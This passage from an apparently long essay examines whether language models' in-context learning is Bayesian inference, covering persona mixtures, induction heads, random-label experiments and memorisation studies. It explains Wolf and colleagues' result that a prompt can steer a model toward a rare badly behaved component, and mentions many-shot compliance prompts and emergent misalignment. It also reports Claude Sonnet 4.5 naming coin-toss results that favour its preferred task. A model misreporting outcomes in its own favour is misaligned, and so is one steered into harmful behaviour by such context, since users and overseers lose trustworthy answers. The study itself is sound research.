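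In a mixture, a persona with a tiny weight is still there. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, work out what follows for developers who try to train bad behaviour away. They divide a model's distribution over texts into two components:

P = α P₁ + (1 − α) P₂

P₁ is the badly behaved component, and α is its weight before the model has read anything. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero and P₁ is distinguishable from P₂, some context can bring the model's behaviour arbitrarily close to that of P₁. The length of this context grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

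The result follows from adding up log odds. After a context s of n sentences,

log odds of P₁ = log [α / (1 − α)] + log [P₁(s) / P₂(s)]

Distinguishable means that in text drawn from P₁, each sentence adds more than some fixed amount β to the last term on average. The average total after n sentences is then more than βn, and at least one text of that length must reach the average. The odds become even at about n = log(1/α) / β. The full bound is

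n = [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

where ε is how far the model's behaviour may still be from the component's.

If β is 2, a component with a weight of one in a thousand reaches even odds after about 3.5 sentences, and one with a weight of one in a million does so after about 6.9. Making the component a thousand times rarer adds only about 3.5 sentences, so training that shrinks an unwanted component without removing it gives limited protection.

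The theorem needs β to stay above zero as the context grows. If the two components become more alike as the text goes on, each new sentence does less to distinguish them, and the logarithmic rule can fail. P₁ must also keep producing bad behaviour after every possible context. The guarantee covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for real models using separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the components, because nobody can extract the true ones. By these estimates, β was about five times larger in a post-trained model than in its base model. The researchers conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from other behaviour, which would partly cancel the benefit.

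No matter how we split a language model's distribution over texts into two parts, conditioning on earlier text reweights the parts by Bayes' rule, even if the network doesn't reason about authors. The empirical question is whether some split gives parts that stay distinct and keep their character over long stretches of text, as people do. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the parts could simply be different sources of training data.

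### Evidence on one subject, predictions on another

Modeling the hidden variable as a person, rather than only as a task, adds a set of traits that go together. Suppose a text by either the careful author A or the careless author B from the earlier example opens with a false statement about chemistry. The reader must then predict whether the next statement, about history, will be true. Before the error, the probability of a true statement was 0.895.

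The chance falls to 0.64, as it would for another statement about chemistry, if carelessness is a trait of the whole person, and does not change if carelessness in chemistry and in history are unrelated. Real people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that one author in ten is careless about each subject, and that half of those who are careless about chemistry are also careless about history. The false statement then raises the probability of carelessness in chemistry from 0.1 to 0.57, which raises the probability of carelessness in history from 0.1 to 0.31.

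| How carelessness in the two subjects is related | Chance that the history statement is true |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.895 |
| Half of those careless about chemistry are careless about history | 0.78 |
| Always found together | 0.64 |

The persona theory's distinctive prediction is that evidence about a writer on one subject should change predictions on others, by an amount that depends on how strongly the traits are correlated among writers. The theory also implies that this effect should vanish once the writer is known, because a reader who is already certain that B wrote the text learns nothing about what B would write on history from what B writes on chemistry.

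Andreas describes an experiment that bears on this. Lin, Hilton and Evans gave language models questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong, preceded by answers to unrelated questions. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. A prompt attributing the earlier answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20%. The Professor Smith prompt also stated outright that the answers were meant to be truthful, so its effect could come from following a description. The conspiracy prompt gives cleaner evidence, because the model had to carry something over from one subject to another. (Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn a "truthful persona" shared by many reliable writers, an idea that a later section examines.)

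Still, the model may have carried over a genre, such as conspiracy websites, rather than a person. A model that had inferred that genre would also expect false answers on the next topic. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs traits that go together in people but not in types of document. The researcher also needs to know how strongly those traits go together before testing the model, because otherwise the theory could fit either a large effect or none.

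*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows what such a test might look like. It describes a persona as fond of risk or averse to it, then asks which sales region to take on, where risk matters, and which colour of phone case to use, where it should not. The first question is needed because a model that ignored the description would also leave the colour unchanged. The paper counts any shift in colour as unwanted spillover. But if bold people do choose brighter phone cases, a Bayesian would consider some shift correct and only the excess an error.

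Some engineers build the dependence between a person's answers into the system. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) combines many persona prompts, each paired with a real person's answer to an earlier question, and uses those answers to help predict how a member of the same group would answer a new one. Because the link is part of the design, the method can't show whether an ordinary language model has learned such links from text alone.

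### Authors, narrators and characters

One text can involve several people. Andreas gave a GPT-3 model a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was described as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Pat was described as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and then, in the narration, that this is incorrect. A single posterior over "the writer" could not produce both Pat's false belief and the narrator's true one.

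A model of such text needs a hidden variable for each voice. Write a for the author, who here also narrates, and c₁ to c_m for the characters. If each character's lines depended only on that character, the probability of a story would be

P(story) = Σ_a P(a) P(narration | a) Π_j [Σ_{c_j} P(c_j | a) P(lines of j | c_j)]

The term P(c_j | a), the probability that author a would invent character c_j, connects the author and character levels. A line of dialogue is direct evidence about the character but only indirect evidence about the author.

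A false line of dialogue can be much weaker evidence against A than a falsehood in the author's own voice, which subtracts 2.485 from the log odds of A in the earlier example. Suppose that A gives characters false lines with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.4, since even careful novelists write about ignorant people. A false line of dialogue then subtracts only 0.288, so almost nine of them would count as much against A as one false sentence in the author's own voice.

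An unreliable narrator adds another level, because the author may know that the narration is false. Quotations, forum threads and interviews nest in the same way, and the predictor has to infer who is speaking before it can use the next words to update the right posterior.

Errors are ambiguous for a similar reason. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who states that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known any better, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. The same three explanations apply to a chatbot's strange mistakes. Marks and colleagues treat only a hidden purpose as evidence against their theory, and attribute most odd errors to the limits of the network that writes the character. The reasoning is sound, but it means that many failures don't count against the theory.

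### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of February 2026 applies this account to chat products. Marks and colleagues don't claim that its ideas are original, and trace them to Andreas and several others. They make one claim about context and another about training.

The claim about context is a literal statement about probabilities. A developer can turn a base model into a crude assistant by having it continue a document formatted as a conversation with a helpful Assistant. Marks and colleagues call this conditioning "in the sense of probability distributions", meaning that helpful replies are the likely continuations of texts that begin this way. They hold that context works the same way after post-training. On their account, a long run of examples in which the Assistant complies with requests it would normally refuse is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies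 with everything. Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes the same effect.

The claim about training, with post-training examples as the evidence, takes this form for inputs xᵢ and desired outputs yᵢ:

p(φ | training) ∝ p(φ) × p(y₁ | x₁, φ) × p(y₂ | x₂, φ) × …

Marks and colleagues say that hypotheses that predicted the output gain weight and those that predicted the opposite lose it, which gives the direction of each change but not its size. They use this claim to explain why a model that has learned to use archaic bird names may go on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century: "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". They give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Both explanations apply the cross-subject prediction to training.

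In this model, post-training does more than select among personas. No persona in the training text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it, and Marks and colleagues describe the network as learning that the Assistant knows the format. The formula doesn't cover this "refining" of the Assistant, because it only reweights personas already in the prior. Marks and colleagues expect the refinement to stay roughly within the space of existing personas. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. Early in pre-training, the network formed directions in its activations that correspond to character traits, and adding these directions to the fully post-trained model still changed its behaviour. This shows that post-training reuses structure from pre-training, but it doesn't test whether the weights on personas change as Bayes'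 rule requires.

Marks and colleagues also find it too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning. In one experiment, a user tells a model that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks it gets, and the model has to complete the user's message by naming the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the side that led to its preferred task in 88% of cases and the other side in 1%. The same bias appeared across many variants, while the base model split about evenly between the two sides. A model that only predicted what users write should not favour the side that the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over when the model writes as someone else, but also that the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

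They discuss that possibility mostly in metaphors, and call this part of their argument "especially informal". The network might be an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. It might instead be a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that switches between personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has. They also imagine an actor playing the Assistant, and a story whose plot turns a helpful Assistant bad. The actor or the story's author would fit into the nested mixture as one more hidden variable, with its own prior and posterior. The shoggoth would not fit, because it is a supposed agent that chooses what the text will be, rather than a hypothesis about who wrote it. Even an accurate posterior over personas would not reveal its aims.

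## The case that the behaviour is not Bayesian inference

The theories of hidden tasks and hidden persons both hold only if a trained network's predictions approximate Bayesian ones. Some sceptics reply that researchers who looked inside transformers found copying and curve-fitting rather than Bayesian inference. Others point to prompts on which models behave as no sensible Bayesian would. A third objection, which is hard to answer by experiment, is that the Bayesian account would fit whatever a model did.

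### Copying from earlier in the text

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to complete a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and, some pages later, "Marie" again, these heads help the model predict "Curie".

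1. At the position of "Curie", a head in an early layer adds the information that the token before it was "Marie".
2. At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer searches for positions that carry this information, and finds "Curie".
3. The later head copies "Curie" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that the network never met in training. The researchers suggest that looser versions, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, may produce most in-context learning. In the transformers they studied, induction heads formed early in training, just as the networks suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was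 mainly correlational.

Later work strengthens the case. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head reduced 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance on artificial sequences and badly hurt the performance of a 3-billion-parameter one. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) traced how the circuit forms in a minimal task. Changes along only three dimensions of the network's parameters account for its formation, and the training time needed grows with the square of the context length. If weights and training dynamics explain the copying, a sceptic can fairly ask what a posterior over authors adds to the explanation.

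A Bayesian can reply that copying can be a way to compute a posterior predictive. Suppose each symbol in a sequence of As and Bs depends only on the one before it, with unknown probabilities. If B has followed A three times out of four, an attention head that averages over the earlier cases predicts B with probability 0.75. A Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67. If B has followed A 30 times out of 40, the two predictions are 0.75 and 0.74. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Edelman and others on sequences of this kind, in which transformers formed "statistical induction heads" that approached the Bayes-optimal prediction.

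A uniform prior can't explain why a network copies a word pair after seeing it once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that prior would give "Curie" a probability of only 2/50,001 of following "Marie" after one appearance of "Marie Curie". A prior concentrated on texts in which the same word nearly always follows "Marie" would give it about 0.91 (this is a Dirichlet prior with a total weight of 0.1 instead of 50,000). The second prior is reasonable, because names do recur in real documents. But a prior chosen after seeing the network copy explains very little about the copying.

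### A step of gradient descent inside a layer

Developers train networks with gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can produce the effect of such a step on the examples in its context while its own weights stay fixed.

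Suppose the context contains N pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the task is to predict the output for a new input x. A linear model predicts Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, and its squared error on the examples is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes it to (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for the new input is then

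ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can calculate the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give. It multiplies the new input x by each earlier input xᵢ, then adds up the earlier outputs weighted by those products. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2, the products are 3 and 6. The weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying it by the learning rate divided by the number of examples, 0.2/2, gives a prediction of 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there from zero. Further layers can perform further steps.

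Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on random regression problems, and its predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. The match held on inputs of a different scale from the training ones. They left out the softmax, which standard attention uses to turn the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. They expect their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

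This mechanism can match Bayes' rule on some data and not on others. In the example, the step produces a slope of 1. A Bayesian also estimates a slope of 1 if the prior is normal and centred on zero and the noise in the outputs has five times the prior's variance. If the examples are instead (3, 6) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line of slope 2, the same Bayesian estimates 50 / (25 + 5), or about 1.67, while the gradient step overshoots to 5. So a layer that always took this one step would not be doing Bayesian regression, even if the two agreed on typical inputs.

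The failure may reflect the limits of a single layer more than those of transformers in general. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner with One Layer of Linear Self-Attention* (2023) proves the result in its title, so a one-layer network that can do no better than one step of gradient descent may still be as close to the Bayesian answer as its design allows. Larger networks came closer to Bayesian estimates in the regression work that Zhou and colleagues survey. The survey also describes several challenges to the gradient-descent account. Shen and others found that the hand-built weights used to demonstrate it don't resemble those of real language models, and that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of examples. Fu and others found that transformers on regression tasks behaved more like Newton's method, which converges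 much faster than gradient descent.

The claim that a language model's behaviour is Bayesian inference concerns the model's predictions, not the circuit that computes them. Induction heads and gradient steps are therefore evidence against the claim only where their predictions differ from those of Bayesian inference.

### Prompts with random labels

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from prompts containing wrong answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 worked examples of a task, such as reviews labelled positive or negative, then replaced each label with a random choice from the same set. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, with two prompting methods each, on up to 26 datasets. Performance generally fell by no more than five percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple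 choice.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated news corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. With the standard prompting method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, the models "do not learn new tasks at test time". A sceptic can add that a good Bayesian learner would not ignore the evidence in how inputs are paired with labels.

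In a post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Xie and Min nevertheless argue, as Wies and colleagues do, that the result fits the Bayesian account, because the inputs, the set of labels and the format can still be enough to identify a task learned in pre-training.

This is true but incomplete, because random labels are also evidence that a Bayesian should notice. Suppose a reader thinks the labels are either correct with probability 0.95 or random, and gives the random hypothesis a prior of one in a thousand. If 8 of the 16 labels are wrong, the evidence favours the random hypothesis by about 590,000 to one, and the reader becomes nearly certain of it. The probability of the correct label on the next example drops from 0.95 to just above 0.5. The correct label is still slightly more probable than the wrong one, so a test that counts only the top answer would show no drop in accuracy.

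Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models gave to labels, as well as their top answers. They tested these open models on nine tasks, with as many examples as the context could hold. When a model did better than guessing with correctly labelled examples, random labels almost always made it significantly worse. Random labels lowered the largest LLaMA-2 model's average log probability for the right label by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, but only 0.04 on one paraphrase test. The models also became less certain, as a Bayesian reasoner should. In some of the LLaMA models, accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing, which could happen when the two labels are almost equally probable and small errors decide the top answer.

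Kossen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Min and colleagues partly to the use of accuracy, which is a coarse measure. They also say that 16 examples are too few to show the full effect, that only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion parameters, and that some of the earlier scores may have been close to chance. The newer and larger models were more sensitive to labels. But instruction-tuned versions of Falcon were often less sensitive than the base versions, and Min and colleagues saw the smallest losses, under one point, in a model trained specifically for in-context learning. Neither study tested models trained with human feedback, and all their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

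Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the models could learn a task that could not have been in their training data. They took private messages between two members of their team, gave the models labelled examples, and asked who wrote each message. Nearly every model did better than chance. This rules out a Bayesian account in which the only hypotheses are tasks from the training data, but not one with a broad prior over writing styles that the examples narrow down.

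### Preferences that evidence does not remove

The results for reversed labels are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. When "positive" consistently marked the negative reviews, the models learned the reversed rule well enough to beat guessing, but as examples accumulated, their certainty levelled off well below what it was with normal labels. On news topics, the largest LLaMA-2 model still had 1.00 more entropy (a measure of uncertainty) at the longest context than it had with normal labels, where complete uncertainty among the four topics would be 1.39. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as they read more examples.

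A simple Bayesian would not get stuck like this. If each label follows the true rule with probability 0.95, every reversed label adds 2.94 to the log odds of the reversed rule. Even with a prior of one in a million, that rule becomes the most probable after five examples, and the difference in certainty soon disappears.

A defender of the Bayesian account can say that the prior contains no reliable author who uses labels backwards, only unreliable ones. A reader with that prior would keep expecting errors however consistent the examples were, just as the reader in the two-author case can never identify a third author who writes only falsehoods. The prior could also explain another result from Kossen and colleagues, that models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than normal labels but faster than reversed ones, and learned both assignments of the letters about equally easily.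 But nobody has shown that only unreliable authors reverse labels on the web, and until someone does, the plateau is evidence against the simple Bayesian account.

The order of the evidence also mattered. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and reversed examples, with the normal ones first, the reversed ones first, or the two alternating. A Bayesian who thinks one fixed rule produced all the labels would make the same prediction in each case, because the log odds add up to the same total in any order. The models' predictions instead favoured the rule used in the most recent examples.

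The Bayesian can reply that documents change subject and speaker. If a reader expects a 0.1 chance that the rule changes after each example, the chance that it stays the same through ten examples is only 0.35, so the reader should give old evidence less weight. That is a sensible belief about web text, but it is a new hypothesis, added to accommodate a result that didn't fit.

### A theory that could fit anything

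A sceptic can object to every such defence of the Bayesian account at once, because any language model is a Bayesian mixture under some choice of hypotheses and prior.

Any language model π can be described as doing Bayesian inference. For texts of 1,000 tokens, each hypothesis can be that the text is one particular sequence, with a prior equal to the probability that π gives to that sequence. Reading the first few tokens eliminates every sequence that begins differently, and Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the rest. The resulting prediction for the next token is exactly the prediction of π. This works for a model that copies, a model that ignores labels and a model that writes nonsense, so we learn nothing about a model by calling it Bayesian in this sense.

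De Finetti's theorem gives a less trivial mixture, but only for exchangeable sequences. In an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, the probability of any particular n digits of which k are ones is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ μ(dθ)

The digits behave as if someone had drawn a rate θ from the distribution μ and then repeatedly tossed a coin that gives a 1 with probability θ. This result requires an infinite sequence. For example, if someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one blue, the two orders are equally likely, but two reds are impossible. In a mixture of independent draws with the same average rate of reds, two reds would have a probability of at least 1/4.

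The theorem guarantees a mathematical representation, but the hidden parameter in it need not exist separately. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw someone returns the ball with another of the same colour. After r reds in n draws, the next ball is red with probability (r + 1) / (n + 2). Ortega and colleagues' network learned the same rule for coins of random bias, but nobody chose a hidden rate for the urn before the draws began. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti*, point out that de Finetti himself advocated modelling the observable sequence directly instead of starting with hidden parameters. Pre-training on next tokens does something similar.

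Even when a language model holds information about a latent variable, that variable may not be an author. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses de Finetti's theorem to motivate a search for a document's topics. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) found that the internal encodings of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT contain information similar to what a standard topic model extracts.

A model's predictions also do not determine how many persons there are. Authors A and B from the earlier example could be replaced with a single author who is as careful as A on nine days in ten, as careless as B on the tenth, and finishes each text in a day. Every possible text would keep the same probability, so an observer could not tell from any amount of the model's text whether it contains two personas or one persona with two moods.

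Even more mixtures of authors are possible when texts are short. Suppose that 80% of texts come from an author whose statements are true with probability 0.9775, and 20% from one whose statements are true with probability 0.565. These authors and proportions differ from those in A and B, but they give the same probability to every text of up to two statements.

| Statements so far | Chance that the next is true, original authors | Chance that the next is true, alternative authors |
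|---|---|---|
| none | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| one false | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| two false | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The ambiguity matters to social scientists who use chatbots in place of survey respondents. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, argues that a model told to answer as a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer imitates what such a farmer might say, based on traces in its training text, rather than drawing from the population of such farmers. Madden also argues that language models have no posterior, because their weights are fixed and their apparent uncertainty comes from sampling. This second argument is weak, because a network with fixed weights can compute a different posterior for each context, as the coin-tossing networks did. Madden also relies on Falck and colleagues' finding that models violate the martingale property, which a later section examines.

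The warning about populations holds despite these objections. Even a perfect posterior over web authors would describe the people who write on the web, not the people who live in the Midwest. Madden cites studies in which simulated answers varied much less than human ones, and a large replication in which simulated participants reproduced about 76% of known main effects but only 27% of interactions. Researchers who treat repeated answers from a model as a sample of people will therefore tend to be overconfident. Madden recommends checking each subgroup against real respondents and using models as predictors within a stated range.

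### What a testable version has to fix

The account can fail a test only if its defenders commit to some part of it, such as the set of hypotheses, before they see the results. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) fixed the hypotheses in small experiments that compared transformers with Bayesian inference over the mixture that best explains their training data. On unfamiliar prompts, the transformers were less prone than Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture. They could also combine familiar parts in new ways on prompts to which every hypothesis gave zero probability, which leaves the posterior undefined. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference using only the training data explains such behaviour. A defender could add hypotheses that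 come from the network's design, but would have to name them before the next experiment.

For ordinary text, a researcher could fix the hypotheses by choosing a set of known authors and measuring how each one writes. The researcher could fix the prior by estimating it once, perhaps from how often each kind of author appears in the training data, and using the same figures for every prompt. If neither is possible, the researcher can still fix how beliefs change with new data. Independent pieces of evidence must add to the log odds, whatever the starting point, and a prior fitted to short prompts must predict the response to longer ones. In the table above, either pair of authors could fit the results after two statements. If both statements are false, the two pairs give different predictions for the third, so a defender who has already committed to one pair can turn out to be wrong.

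## The case for Bayesian behaviour within limits of capacity and training

Some researchers accept much of the sceptics' evidence and still defend a Bayesian account. They argue that a trained transformer departs from exact Bayesian inference in the ways expected of a rational learner with a finite network, finite training and a bias towards simple solutions. To make this theory testable, researchers have to state the limits first and then predict the departures from them.

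### What a system computes and how it does so

The position draws on David Marr's proposal to describe any computational system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) sets them out for artificial systems. The computational level covers the system's goal, its inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that achieve the goal. The implementation level covers the physical parts or software that run them.

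The claim that a model predicts with the posterior predictive is a computational-level claim. Induction heads and the table of counts in the two-author example belong to the levels below.

Rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson introduced, starts from the computational level. The researcher works out which behaviour would best serve a goal in a given environment, then checks whether people or machines behave that way. Resource-rational analysis also accounts for the time and other resources that computing uses. For example, a shopper who rounds every price before adding up the bill gets a slightly wrong total, but may be making the best use of a few seconds.

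*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this blurs Marr's levels, because the principle of optimisation now applies to the algorithm as well as the goal. The paper also mentions a more basic doubt, raised by some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind, that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. If the same is true of transformers, their departures from Bayes' rule could be by-products of training with no rational basis.

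### Networks that learn more than their training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the main finding that the theory has to explain. In its experiments, a task is a hidden vector w of eight weights. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples from one task, and each example pairs an input x of eight random numbers with an output y = w · x plus noise. A transformer has to predict each output from the examples before it.

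Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. The inputs and noise were new in each sequence, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the sequences. The researchers then tested it on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

They compared the network with two Bayesian estimators. A memorising estimator knows the M training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

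ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp[ −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ² ]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A generalising estimator knows only that tasks come from the normal distribution. Its estimate is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while pulling the weights towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the earlier inputs, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

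An example with one weight shows how the memoriser and ridge regression differ. Suppose the training tasks have only two slopes, 1 and −1, and the inputs so far are 1 and 2. If the outputs are 1 and 2, the memoriser estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives 5 / 5.25, or 0.95. If the outputs are 3 and 6, the memoriser still estimates 1, because that is the closest slope on its list, while ridge regression gives 15 / 5.25, or 2.86. Ridge regression is therefore slightly less accurate on a training task but far more accurate on a new one.

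With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its performance moved towards that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more sequences per task, which should have made memorising easier. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra training did move the network towards the memoriser. But somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and the extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression.

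Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the optimal predictor for the training data is the memoriser. A network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than the memoriser would, which conflicts with the theory that pre-training turns a network into a Bayesian mixture over its training tasks. But ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian estimator, with the normal distribution as its prior. The network seems to have learned the wider family of tasks from a finite sample of it.

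The transformer also did better than a memoriser with only a vague memory of the training tasks, which would have been a simpler explanation of its performance. The researchers built this memoriser by blurring each task in the original memoriser's list into a small cloud of similar tasks, and they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The threshold is further evidence against vague memory, because it only about doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights per task, from 8 to 16 and then 32, whereas a list that covered the possible tasks would have to grow exponentially.

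The threshold also depended on the network. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered it. These results fit the idea that limited capacity pushes networks away from memorising, although widening the larger network did not change the threshold.

### Weighing fit against complexity

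Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They treat the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G as two hypotheses that training weighs against each other. The network's prediction is then an average of the two:

prediction = p M(next | context) + (1 − p) G(next | context)

The weight p on the memoriser depends on how long the network has trained and how many tasks it has seen. In log odds,

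log [p / (1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for the memoriser's extra complexity. The researchers estimate this penalty by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, which for the memoriser include the full list of tasks. As in the two-author example, the log odds are the sum of a prior, which favours the simpler predictor, and evidence, which favours the one with the lower loss.

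The formula has three free parameters, each describing a limit of the learner or its training. An ideal Bayesian's evidence would grow in proportion to N, but α makes the learner's evidence grow more slowly, in line with the power-law curves that training losses usually follow. γ sets the scale of the evidence. β, an exponent on the compressed sizes within ΔK, determines how heavily complexity counts.

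Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks in each training set.

- In the urn setting, a sequence is a series of draws from one urn, whose mix of ball types is fixed. The memoriser compares the draws with the urns it knows, and the generaliser adds one to the count of each ball type and predicts from the totals.
- The regression setting resembles that of Raventós and colleagues.
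- In the classification setting, each sequence shows noisy items with labels and ends with another noisy version of one of them. The memoriser recalls the label from training, while the generaliser copies it from the most similar items in the context.

For each network design and setting, the researchers fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and held out the other 20%. They report an almost perfect match to the transformers' outputs on both parts. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance on average. In the urn setting, its rank correlation with the network's outputs was 0.97, and in classification the two agreed 92% of the time. The values of p correlated at 0.98 or above with a separate measure, not used for fitting, of how close each network was to the two predictors.

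The fits also gave a lower β for networks with wider layers, so larger networks penalise complexity less and memorise more. This matches the effect of capacity on the threshold in the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues.

### Generalising first and memorising later

According to the formula, a network trained on a moderate number of tasks should generalise at first and memorise later. Researchers had already seen in-context learning appear and then fade during training, an effect they call transience. The formula adds a prediction of when it happens. Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point:

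N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.02 and the complexity penalty ΔK is 4. After 10,000 training steps, the log odds are −2 and the memoriser has a weight of 0.12. Its weight reaches 0.5 at 40,000 steps and 0.88 at 90,000. If more tasks doubled the complexity penalty to 8, the crossover would move to 160,000 steps, four times as late. The wait grows faster than the penalty, and it grows further because a longer list of tasks more closely resembles the whole family, which shrinks ΔL.

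In the urn experiments, the crossover did come disproportionately later as the number of tasks rose. For 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for up to 2 million and 10 million steps respectively. In those two cases, the networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than the formula predicted.

If ΔL is close to zero, the crossover may never happen. Wurgaft and colleagues think this explains the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. They think networks above the threshold are still moving towards the memoriser, but too slowly to reach it. In regression networks that kept generalising throughout a 100,000-step run, they found that the distance to the memoriser was shrinking faster than the distance to ridge regression.

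This is weaker than the refutation they claim. The network's distance to ridge regression was also still shrinking, so they are extrapolating when they predict an eventual turn towards the memoriser. In support, they point to networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, but those numbers are well below the thresholds in the earlier experiments. Raventós and colleagues had also trained their smaller network for 2 million steps, and above its threshold they saw no such turn. Both groups' data fit either a permanent change or a turn that comes only after very long training.

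Other work explains transience through circuits inside the network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the strategy that wins in the long run combines recall from the weights with use of the context, and that the strategies can help each other develop. A contest between two fixed predictors leaves out this cooperation. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the generalising solution from the memorising one by keeping only its Gaussian statistics, roughly the average task and the spread around it. A learner that picks up those simple statistics first would generalise early and memorise later without weighing hypotheses. At Marr's computational level, this could be Wurgaft and colleagues' theory in another form, since both make the simpler solution come first.

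### Sudden shifts in a large model

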